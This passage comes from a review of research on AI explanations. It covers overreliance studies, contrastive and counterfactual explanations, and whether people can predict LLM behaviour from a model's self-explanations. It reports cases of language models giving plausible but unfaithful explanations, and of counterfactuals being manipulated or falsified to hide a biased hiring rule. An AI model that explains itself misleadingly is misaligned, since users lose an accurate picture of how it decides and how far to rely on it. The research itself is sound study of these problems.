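| Adding a highlighted path, easy maze | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) | 46% |
| Adding a highlighted path, medium maze | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) | 29% |
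| Adding a highlighted path, hard maze | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) | 15% |
| The same, in a later experiment with bonuses | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) | 8% |
| Highlighting the path instead of describing it, hard maze | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) | 16% |
| Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents, hard maze | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) | 28% |

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, where they saved the most work. They made no detectable difference in the easy mazes, and the estimate for medium mazes is too uncertain to show whether they helped. Written directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

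Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued explanations by letting them choose between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving it with one for fewer. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work in checking the AI's answer.

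This account could explain why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit. Reading a review takes little effort even without an explanation, and checking an argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering it. The account explains less well why explanations sometimes make people accept more wrong answers. If an explanation is too much trouble to check, a person who only weighs effort against benefit should ignore it. For acceptance to rise, the explanation must also make the AI seem more reliable, as an explanation did for the speaker in Tešić and Hahn's experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept such effects small, for example by giving their AI no name and calling its answers suggestions.

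The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers designed each path to reveal any mistake, whereas real explanations are often incomplete or inaccurate. They had earlier begun two pre-registered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not seem large, so they stopped the studies early and did not report the figures. They think people could skim even the longer passages so easily that the highlights saved little work. That is plausible, but all their positive evidence still comes from mazes.

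*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations must let people verify the AI's answer if the person and the AI are to do better together than either would alone. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. People can check a proposed path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall. But when an AI highlights the word "disappointed" to explain why it labeled a film review negative, people still have to read the review to check the label, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

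Fok and Weld add that in many tasks, no explanation can make the AI's answer easy to verify. Nobody can check today whether a student will drop out next year or a borrower will repay a loan. They therefore distinguish between whether relying on the AI led to a correct answer and whether it was sensible at the time. Someone who follows an AI that usually outperforms her has acted sensibly even when its answer turns out to be wrong. By that standard, some of what researchers count as overreliance in experiments is not a mistake.

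Their rule applies to single decisions, but explanations can also help people judge a whole system, as the highlighted word "Posting" did for the newsgroup classifier.

### Averages across many experiments

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people performed better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. They found no significant difference in performance between people who got explanations and people who got the same kind of AI help without them.

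*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well they did together.

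Neither result rules out a benefit in particular tasks, since an average can combine explanations that make answers easy to check with explanations that only persuade. Both meta-analyses also measured overall performance, which could hide a rise in overreliance if greater acceptance of right answers offset it.

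## What do contrastive and counterfactual explanations add?

Most of the explanations in those experiments gave reasons only for the AI's answer. When a system highlights "disappointed" in a film review, the reader gets a reason to call the review negative but doesn't learn why the model chose "negative" over "positive" or what would have changed its answer. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation that would provide this information, many of them based on an idea from philosophy.

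### Fact and foil

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2018) argues that "why" questions usually contain a hidden comparison. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In his example, Elizabeth opens a door and someone asks her why. "Because I was hot" is a good answer if he expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been just as good a reason for that. Like the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

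Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people explain an event by giving its causes. Most events have many causes, and the foil, the alternative the event is contrasted with, helps determine which are worth mentioning. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India after a drought and a failure to store food. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in another year. It can't explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but the lack of stored food might.

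The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule: cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused him to visit Oxford. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still satisfy Lewis's rule but would no longer explain his choice.

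Some AI explanations have the same fault. Rudin's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so neither could explain why a network would answer "husky" rather than "flute". Miller (2018), in a paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, describes a program that correctly identifies a crow in a picture. Someone who asks why it didn't answer "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. The magpie's white colouring helps to answer her question, but the beak, feathers and feet don't, because both birds have them.

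An explanation can be short if it only has to cover the difference between fact and foil, and the foil also shows what the questioner doesn't understand. But people often leave the foil unsaid. A system could assume it is "anything else", but Miller reports Lipton's argument that the system would then have to list every cause of the fact. For the film review, the only possible foil is "positive". The newsgroup classifier has 20 classes, so each answer has 19 possible foils, and a system that picks the wrong one will answer a different question from the one the person asked. Philosophers disagree about whether every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think some people are just curious about how something came about.

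### A contrast, a changed input and an objection

People often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as if they meant the same thing, and they may also assume that either kind of explanation argues against the AI's answer. The film review shows the differences:

| | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Why the model gave this answer rather than another | "Iran" counted more towards "negative" than "Interesting" counted towards "positive" |
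| Counterfactual input | What the model does with a changed input | When "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", the verdict is "positive" |
| Argument against the answer | Why the answer may be wrong | The reviewer wanted a longer film, so he probably liked it |

A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual input changes a possible cause of the outcome. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual but not contrastive, because they don't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. The reader has to work out for herself what changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" implies about the original verdict.

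A contrastive explanation can be as one-sided and unfaithful as any other. For example, "negative rather than positive, because the reviewer was disappointed" has a fact and a foil, but it misdescribes a model that relied on the word "Iran". A counterfactual input is harder to fake if someone ran the model on the changed text, because the result shows what the model did. If a chatbot only writes that it would have answered differently without the word "Iran", it is making a prediction that may be wrong.

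An argument against the answer doesn't have to involve the model. For example, someone who had never seen the model could point out that the reviewer wanted a longer film. Miller similarly distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, which means giving reasons why it is a good one.

### The nearest input with a different answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactual inputs to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. She could use this to understand the decision, contest it or work out what to change before she applies again. None of this requires the bank to reveal how its model works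 or the applicant to understand it.

To find such an input, they reverse the usual way of training a model. In training, a computer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs are right. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output is the one the person wanted:

minimise over *x*′, maximise over *λ*:  *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

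In this formula, *x* is the original input, *x*′ the changed one, *f*(*x*′) the model's output for it and *y*′ the output the person wanted. The squared part measures how far the output is from *y*′, and *d* measures how far *x*′ is from *x*. The computer finds the best *x*′ for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* to give the squared part more weight, until the output is close enough to *y*′. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

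The answer depends on what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people in the data typically are from the median for that feature. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

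An invented loan model shows what the method adds to a highlight. The model calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 4

with income in units of 10,000, and the bank approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments scores 6 − 6 − 4 = −4.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear one missed payment | −1 | Refuse |
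| Clear both missed payments | 2 | Approve |
| Raise income to 50,000 | 0 | Approve |
| Clear one missed payment and raise income to 35,000 | 0 | Approve |

A highlight of "missed payments" would be faithful, because they lowered the applicant's score by six points. But she couldn't tell from the highlight that she would have to clear both missed payments to change the decision, or that she could instead leave them on her record and earn 20,000 more.

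If the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, clearing both payments and raising her income to 50,000 are each a distance of 2. The mixed route is the nearest, at 1.5. If the deviation for income is 20,000, raising her income becomes the nearest route, at a distance of 1. So the same applicant could get different advice from the same model if the bank calculated the deviations from different data. She may also be unable to make the nearest change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend showing several counterfactual inputs when that is more useful than showing only the nearest.

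She might also ask why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour. If he has the same income and no missed payments, the missed payments explain the difference. If he has two missed payments and an income of 50,000, his income explains it. Miller calls this a bi-factual question, because both outcomes happened, and he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed it. In a study he quotes, some intensive-care clinicians wanted such comparisons and asked to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

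Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission-test scores and race. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the method produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were valid. After they ruled those out, it still proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a distance based on median deviations, it proposed sensible changes, such as a test score of 34 instead of 39 for a white student whose prediction was slightly above average.

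For each of the two Black students, the nearest input had higher test scores and listed the student's race as white, which exposed the network's use of race. For the three white students, only the scores differed. Wachter and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to those students' results, because each counterfactual input reveals only some of what a decision depends on. A white student who saw only her own counterfactual would have no reason to suspect that the network used race.

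The nearest input that changes a model's output can also be useless as an explanation. In photographs, changes too small for a person to notice can make a network name a completely different object. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers search for such changes with much the same mathematics that is used to find counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual input has to be realistic as well as close to the original.

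### Changing the words

There is no halfway point between "Iran" and "Hawaii", so methods for text have to search through possible rewordings. One early method, by Martens and Provost, removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it "adult". Deleting words can leave broken sentences, and later methods use language models to write more natural edits. MiCE, from 2021, blanks out parts of a text and has a language model fill the gaps with words that fit a chosen foil. It then looks for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer to that foil. Polyjuice, from the same year, is a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite a sentence according to a requested type of edit. It isn't tied to any one classifier, so someone has to run the classifier on each new sentence to see whether the answer changes.

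Jacovi and Goldberg propose contrastive highlights, which leave the text as it is and vary how much of it the model sees. Suppose a reader thinks the film review is positive. She chooses "positive" as the foil and marks the words that she thinks support it, perhaps "Interesting movie". The system then runs the model on those words alone. If the verdict isn't "positive", she learns that the model doesn't treat them as evidence for her view. If it is, the system searches for the shortest highlight that includes her words and restores the original verdict:

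*h*_c = the shortest highlight containing *h* for which *m*(*h*_c ⊙ *x*) = *m*(*x*)

Here *h* is the reader's words, *x* is the full text and *m* is the model. If the system had to add only "Iran" to get back to "negative", the reader would know which word to suspect.

Jacovi and Goldberg tried this on a news classifier that had labeled a report about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model correctly labeled the article as business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" caused the mistake again.

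The Siemens example also shows a weakness, since three different words passed the same test. If "disappointed" and "Iran" were each enough to turn "Interesting movie" negative, the system might add "disappointed", and the reader would not learn that "Iran" has the same effect. The model may also treat a few isolated words differently from a whole review. Editing the full review avoids this problem, though the new words have their own associations.

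### What one edit can settle

In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, the reader was 72% sure that the model had relied on "disappointed" after seeing that word highlighted. Now she changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" and runs the model again. Suppose the verdict becomes "positive" 95% of the time if the model relied on "Iran", and 5% of the time if it relied on "disappointed".

The edit would divide the 87 cases (out of 100) in which the system highlighted "disappointed" roughly as follows:

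| After the edit | Model relied on "disappointed" | Model relied on "Iran" | Chance that it relied on "disappointed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | 3 | 23 | 12% |
| Verdict stays the same | 60 | 1 | 98% |

Either result of the edit gives her much stronger evidence than the highlight did. Each result is 19 times as likely under one account as under the other, whereas the likelihood ratio for the highlight was 1.125.

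The edit is informative only because the two accounts predict different results. If she changed "movie" to "film", both would predict the same verdict as before, so she would still be 72% sure. If she rewrote the whole review as "Wonderful film about Hawaii", both would predict "positive", and she would see a large change but learn nothing about which word had mattered. Asking a suspected extrovert how to liven up a party has the same flaw.

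She may also have overlooked an account. If either word is enough for a negative verdict, changing "Iran" will make no difference, and she will wrongly conclude that the model relied on "disappointed" alone. A separate edit, changing "disappointed" to "surprised", would help. Leaving chance aside, the accounts predict these verdicts:

| What the model needs for "negative" | "Iran" becomes "Hawaii" | "disappointed" becomes "surprised" |
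|---|---|---|
| "disappointed" | Negative | Positive |
| "Iran" | Positive | Negative |
| Either word | Negative | Negative |
| Both words | Positive | Positive |

Even then, the verdict might change because the model is biased toward reviews that mention Hawaii. Trying several other countries would help rule that out.

A method that searches for small edits could also find "Iran" for a reader who would never have thought to test it. This may be the most useful thing counterfactual inputs add for someone already satisfied with "disappointed" as the explanation. The benefit depends on who chooses the edits, because a company could show the reader only those that left the verdict unchanged.

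None of these edits tests whether the review is negative. Suppose the same model is given a review that calls a film about Iran dull and badly acted. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" might change the verdict to "positive". That would show that the model relied on an irrelevant word, but "negative" would still be the right verdict. Similarly, the bank's advice about missed payments can be accurate even if people who miss payments usually repay their loans. A reader who discovers that the model relied on "Iran" has good reason to stop trusting its verdict, but she still has to read the review to find out whether the verdict is wrong.

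### Predicting what the model will do next

Changing the input can also test the explanation itself. If an explanation accurately describes how a model works, people who have read it should be able to predict the model's answers to new questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

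Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to yes-or-no questions, then used language models to write related questions. People judged what each explanation implied about the model's answer to a related question, and set the question aside if the explanation implied nothing about it. Chen and colleagues then measured precision, which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as people had inferred. They also measured how varied those questions were, because people learn little about the model from an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question.

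Precision was about 80%, so when people thought they could infer the model's answer from an explanation, they were wrong about one time in five. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered "no". Precision did not correlate with plausibility. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make them more precise.

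The measure detects bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, on questions it had originally answered correctly, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But people didn't always agree about what an explanation implied. Some people thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans was enough to tell how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, but others didn't.

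People might have predicted many of the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore tested whether people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the same design to language models. People and two AI judges saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, with and without the model's explanation.

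Explanations improved the predictions of both people and AI judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. Justifications that the model wrote after answering helped slightly more than reasoning it wrote beforehand, even though they could not have influenced the answer.

These gains may overstate how much the judges learned. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than a coin toss, probably because judges could decline to guess. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from judges answering more often. The gains also depended on how Hong and Roth had changed the questions. When they added helpful facts, the stronger judge already predicted 62.7% of the answers without an explanation, so it had less to gain from one. The gains were smaller in *A Positive Case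 for Faithfulness*, where models also made the predictions.

Other researchers are extending the test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison for written justifications and for importance scores put into words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) considers longer outputs, such as news summaries, whose exact wording nobody could predict. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict only that its summary of a report on the 2024 Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony.

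People can pass this test and still accept wrong answers. If the model answers that penguins can fly, "all birds can fly" is a precise explanation of its behaviour. A reader who believes that all birds can fly will predict the model's answer correctly and agree with it.

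## Do contrastive and counterfactual explanations improve people's decisions?

Few researchers have tested whether contrastive and counterfactual explanations help people make better decisions. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations tested it on users. Existing experiments have had mixed results. In a small experiment, people who saw counterfactuals accepted far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. In a much larger one, contrastive explanations taught people something about the task but did not help them reject the AI's mistakes.

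### Judging stroke patients' movements

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients bringing a cup to the mouth. They judged how completely each patient made the movement, or whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning back. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's score with an explanation and gave a final answer.

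Each participant judged eight cases with each of two kinds of explanation. One was a chart of the three movement features with the highest SHAP scores. The other added sentences to that chart describing how those features would have to change for the AI to give a different score. In one case, the AI would have scored the patient's range of motion as limited instead of full if the shoulder and elbow had moved less.

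Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on five of every eight. The table shows how adding counterfactuals changed the number of AI scores people accepted.

| | Wrong scores accepted | Right scores accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) |
| Everyone | 39 fewer of 85 (−46 points) | 10 fewer of 51 (−20 points) |

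Lee and Chew describe this as a 21% reduction in overreliance, and later papers have repeated the figure. But by Lee and Chew's own counts, 21% is the net gain in correct decisions. People accepted 39 fewer wrong scores and 10 fewer correct ones, a net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136. Overreliance fell by much more than 21%, but underreliance also rose, which the 21% figure doesn't show.

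The therapists seem to have become more sceptical of all the AI's scores, since their rejections of right and wrong scores rose by nearly the same amount. The laypeople became more selective. With a more accurate AI, one that was right more than about 52% of the time for therapists or 81% for laypeople, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced the number of right decisions. Across all the patients, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) was 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. In ordinary use, the therapists would probably have lost more by doubting its right answers than they gained by catching its wrong ones.

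The benefit to laypeople may also be smaller than the counts suggest. When the AI was wrong, their scores fell from first answer to final answer by 18 points with the chart alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals added. That four-point difference is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer mistakes in 50 decisions, unless their first answers already differed between the two sets of cases.

With 17 participants, none of these estimates is precise. People also spent 18 seconds longer on each decision when they had counterfactuals to read, so the extra time may have helped as much as the content. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group that read something else of the same length.

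### Explaining the reader's likely mistake

A contrastive explanation is most useful when its foil is the answer the reader had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried to predict that answer. They had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities.

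For Natalie, the AI suggested pilates. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits, and the fact that people often do it indoors and in groups. The contrastive explanation began with the claim that many people would choose resistance training. It presented resistance training as possibly better for building muscle but pilates as better for flexibility, and left out everything the two exercises had in common.

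To produce such explanations, Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices. The first supplied the right answer, which the AI suggested, and the second supplied the foil, the answer a person would be likely to choose. The system used the expert's weights to score both answers on each consideration, such as flexibility, and subtracted the foil's score from the suggestion's. GPT-4 then turned the differences into prose.

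Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the AI and another five alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the middle questions. The first column of results is the average score on the last five questions, adjusted for participants' scores on the first five.

| Explanation | Right answers afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 32% | – |
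| One-sided | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from explanations that addressed their likely mistake than from one-sided explanations. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted. The advantage over a randomly chosen foil could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much predicting the mistake mattered. But even the random foils were fairly sensible, because any exercise on the list would have suited some of Natalie's needs.

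Learning more did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. People using the AI were right 58% of the time with one-sided explanations and 56% with predicted foils, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the groups with AI, people were right on only 14% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it. These averages imply that people with AI accepted about 73% of its correct suggestions. Because overall accuracy was similar across these groups, the contrast probably had no large effect on how often people accepted correct suggestions.

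Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their design gave contrastive explanations little chance to reduce overreliance. To make the AI's errors believable, they had it suggest the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose. The explanation compared that answer with a foil, which was the next most likely wrong answer. Participants therefore learned why one wrong answer was worse than the other, but nothing in the explanation pointed to the right one.

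Using the person's own answer as the foil should have solved this whenever that answer was right. But when the AI was wrong, the system told these people why their right answer was worse than its own, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this direct criticism was persuasive. If the person had already chosen the same exercise as the AI, the system had no disagreement to explain, so it gave a one-sided explanation supporting their choice. Since the AI's errors imitated common human errors, people must often have received this support for a wrong choice, when they most needed a contrast.

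After seeing contrastive explanations with predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were right 52% of the time without help, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The questionnaire measures, among other things, how willing people are to weigh new evidence against what they believe. If that difference holds up, the people most prone to confirmation bias may learn the least from contrastive explanations.

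### One changed input or a range

Results also depend on how a system presents the change and who reads it. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin compared four common types of explanation in a randomised experiment. Lee and Chew conclude from this study that the effects can differ greatly with people's knowledge of the subject. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) lists it among studies in which counterfactuals did not significantly improve trust.

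Röber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals work better as ranges. For example, a single counterfactual might be that a model would value a house €50,000 lower if it had 96 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 92 to 98 square metres. Readers could learn more from a range about how the model behaves, and they are less likely to think that one exact figure matters.

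In the experiment, 236 people recruited online estimated Dutch house prices. They saw an AI's prediction with either no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual or an interval. Errors were smaller with all three kinds of explanation than with none, by 0.097 for SHAP scores, 0.123 for single counterfactuals and 0.164 for intervals on the study's standardised scale. Only the reduction for intervals was statistically significant, though the one for single counterfactuals came close (p = 0.079).

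Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so their results don't clearly show that intervals are superior, although they say they do. Their study also failed to confirm the benefit that several earlier studies had found for single counterfactuals. But the estimated effect of single counterfactuals was three quarters as large as that of intervals, so the study provides little evidence that single counterfactuals do nothing.

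The meaning of the smaller errors is also unclear. In the next stage, people saw only the details of a house and guessed both its price and the AI's prediction. No group did significantly better than another, so people had not learned to predict the model. In the last stage, they chose between giving their own estimate and using the AI's. People who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation, but only when they had all the details of the house.

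The AI's estimates tended to be better than people's, so anything that kept people closer to its predictions could have reduced their errors in the first stage, even if they followed it just as closely when it was badly wrong. Röber and colleagues did not separate good predictions from bad ones, so we can't tell from their results whether intervals lead to appropriate reliance or just more reliance.

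### Biased advice that outlasts the AI

An explanation can also affect decisions that people make later, without the AI. To test this, Kuhl and Bush asked people to act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates, using a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 alone again. The supposed AI was a simple rule that, whenever a man and a woman competed, recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, regardless of the candidates' scores.

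Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These explanations were false, because the AI's rule was based on gender and a higher score would have made no difference. The system generated each explanation by finding a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker and presenting it as the reason.

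Only eight of the 294 people whose answers passed the quality checks mentioned any systematic bias. The explanations made no significant difference to trust or to how often people followed the recommendations, which ranged from 63% to 75% across the groups.

The explanations did seem to affect people's later choices. Kuhl and Bush took pairs of a man and a woman with equal total scores and compared how often people chose the man before and after using the AI. People who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted away from it.

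An unbiased person would not have shifted in either direction, so this was not a move towards fairness. Kuhl and Bush suggest that people partly sensed the bias and overcorrected. A simpler possibility is that the explanations made people think better of candidates of the rejected candidate's gender, because every explanation for a mixed-gender pair described how the rejected candidate could have won.

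The result may be noise, in which case neither account is needed. Only 130 of the 294 participants saw at least one equally matched pair both before and after using the AI, and most of those 130 probably saw just one or two each time. With so few choices per person, the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it. Because neither candidate in these pairs was better, the experiment also can't show whether counterfactuals help people tell right advice from wrong.

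### Liking an explanation

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation, which is easier than measuring how it affects their decisions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations from software agents that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. If someone asks why an agent fetching coffee picked up its own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including the absence of a colleague who keeps coffee in her office. If they ask why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough, namely that its own card was available and that its settings rank that card above a colleague's.

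In an online survey, 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 among people who read contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 among those who read full explanations. But contrastive explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation, and they improved people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of six situations.

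Nobody in the survey had to accept or reject advice, so the higher trust is not evidence that people would rely on the systems appropriately. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, which makes more trust look like an improvement, but a contrastive explanation might have raised trust just as much in a robot that performed badly.

People did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations either. They preferred them in two situations, preferred the full explanations in two, and showed no clear preference in the others. In one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one gave the robot's reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suspects that readers hadn't expected the robot to toss it, and the explanation left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

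Preferences also depend on what people want to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare explanations of unexpected events in a smart home. Participants favoured ordinary causal explanations when they were in a hurry, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem. This is useful for designing smart-home devices, but the study didn't test whether either kind of explanation helps people notice wrong advice.

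People in the stroke study rated the system with counterfactuals as less useful and more frustrating than the chart alone, even though the counterfactuals had helped them reject wrong scores. They also trusted it less, giving it 45 out of 100 compared with 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the 37.5% of cases in which the AI was right. That comparison is fair for this test, but a trust rating of 45 would have been far too low for the AI's usual performance.

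Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt. People who felt more connected to the AI, a rating that included trust, were more accurate overall but also accepted more of its wrong suggestions, as would be expected if they simply followed it more often. People who received criticism of their own answer felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil, but they learned about as much.

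### Choosing a convenient counterfactual

A true counterfactual can still mislead if someone picks it from many. The loan applicant with two missed payments had several routes to approval, and the bank could show her whichever one made its decision look most reasonable. Readers can be selective too. Someone who trusts the film-review model could try a few harmless edits, see the same verdict each time, and stop before changing "Iran".

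One reply is to show several different counterfactuals. Trapp and colleagues note that DiCE, the software behind the counterfactuals in the stroke study, is designed to produce a varied set. This makes it harder to hide an awkward fact by showing only one convenient change, but whoever runs the software still decides what can vary. Longer explanations also take more effort to read, and people may stop reading something they see every time. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), reasons against an AI's answer helped people more when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared with every answer.

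Slack and colleagues (2021) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that developers could abuse counterfactuals more deliberately, through the model itself. A search for counterfactuals can stop at the first acceptable change it finds near the applicant's data, even if an easier one exists. A developer who knows how the search works could train the model so that, for some applicants, the search finds hard changes and misses easier ones nearby. Each counterfactual would be true, but an auditor who saw only those the search returned might conclude that the bank treated everyone alike.

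Wachter and colleagues repeat their search from several starting points, which offers some protection. Letting someone other than the developer choose the starting points and run further edits would offer more. Running edits would also help expose false counterfactuals like those in the hiring experiment. Anyone who could have raised candidate B's education score and rerun the system would have seen the recommendation stay the same.

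### Which features may change?

A system that generates counterfactuals needs rules about what it may change, and readers seldom see those rules. This is one of the main objections that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) raise in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In the house-price study, for example, Röber and colleagues did not let the counterfactuals change a house's postcode, its energy efficiency or its status as a monument. Owners can improve a house's energy efficiency, unlike its postcode, but participants would never have seen a counterfactual that changed it, however much it affected the prediction.

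Lee and Chew were stricter, allowing changes only to the features that SHAP had already picked out and only within the range of the patients' normal movements. These limits kept the counterfactuals realistic but prevented them from showing a therapist a feature missing from the chart.

Researchers often defend such limits as plausibility constraints, which stop a system from recommending impossible changes. Trapp and colleagues go further and generally discard changes the user cannot make, such as a change in the weather. Discarding them makes sense when the user wants to turn off a lamp, but it can be a serious mistake when the user wants to know whether to believe a model.

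In the hiring experiment, for example, a filter for practical advice would remove gender from the list of possible changes, because a candidate can't change gender to suit an employer. Yet changing only the gender is the edit that would have exposed the biased rule. Counterfactuals that no student could have acted on also showed Wachter and colleagues that their network used race. A system may therefore need two sets of rules, one for advising people and another for testing the model, and it should show readers which set it used.

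### Mistaking the model for the world

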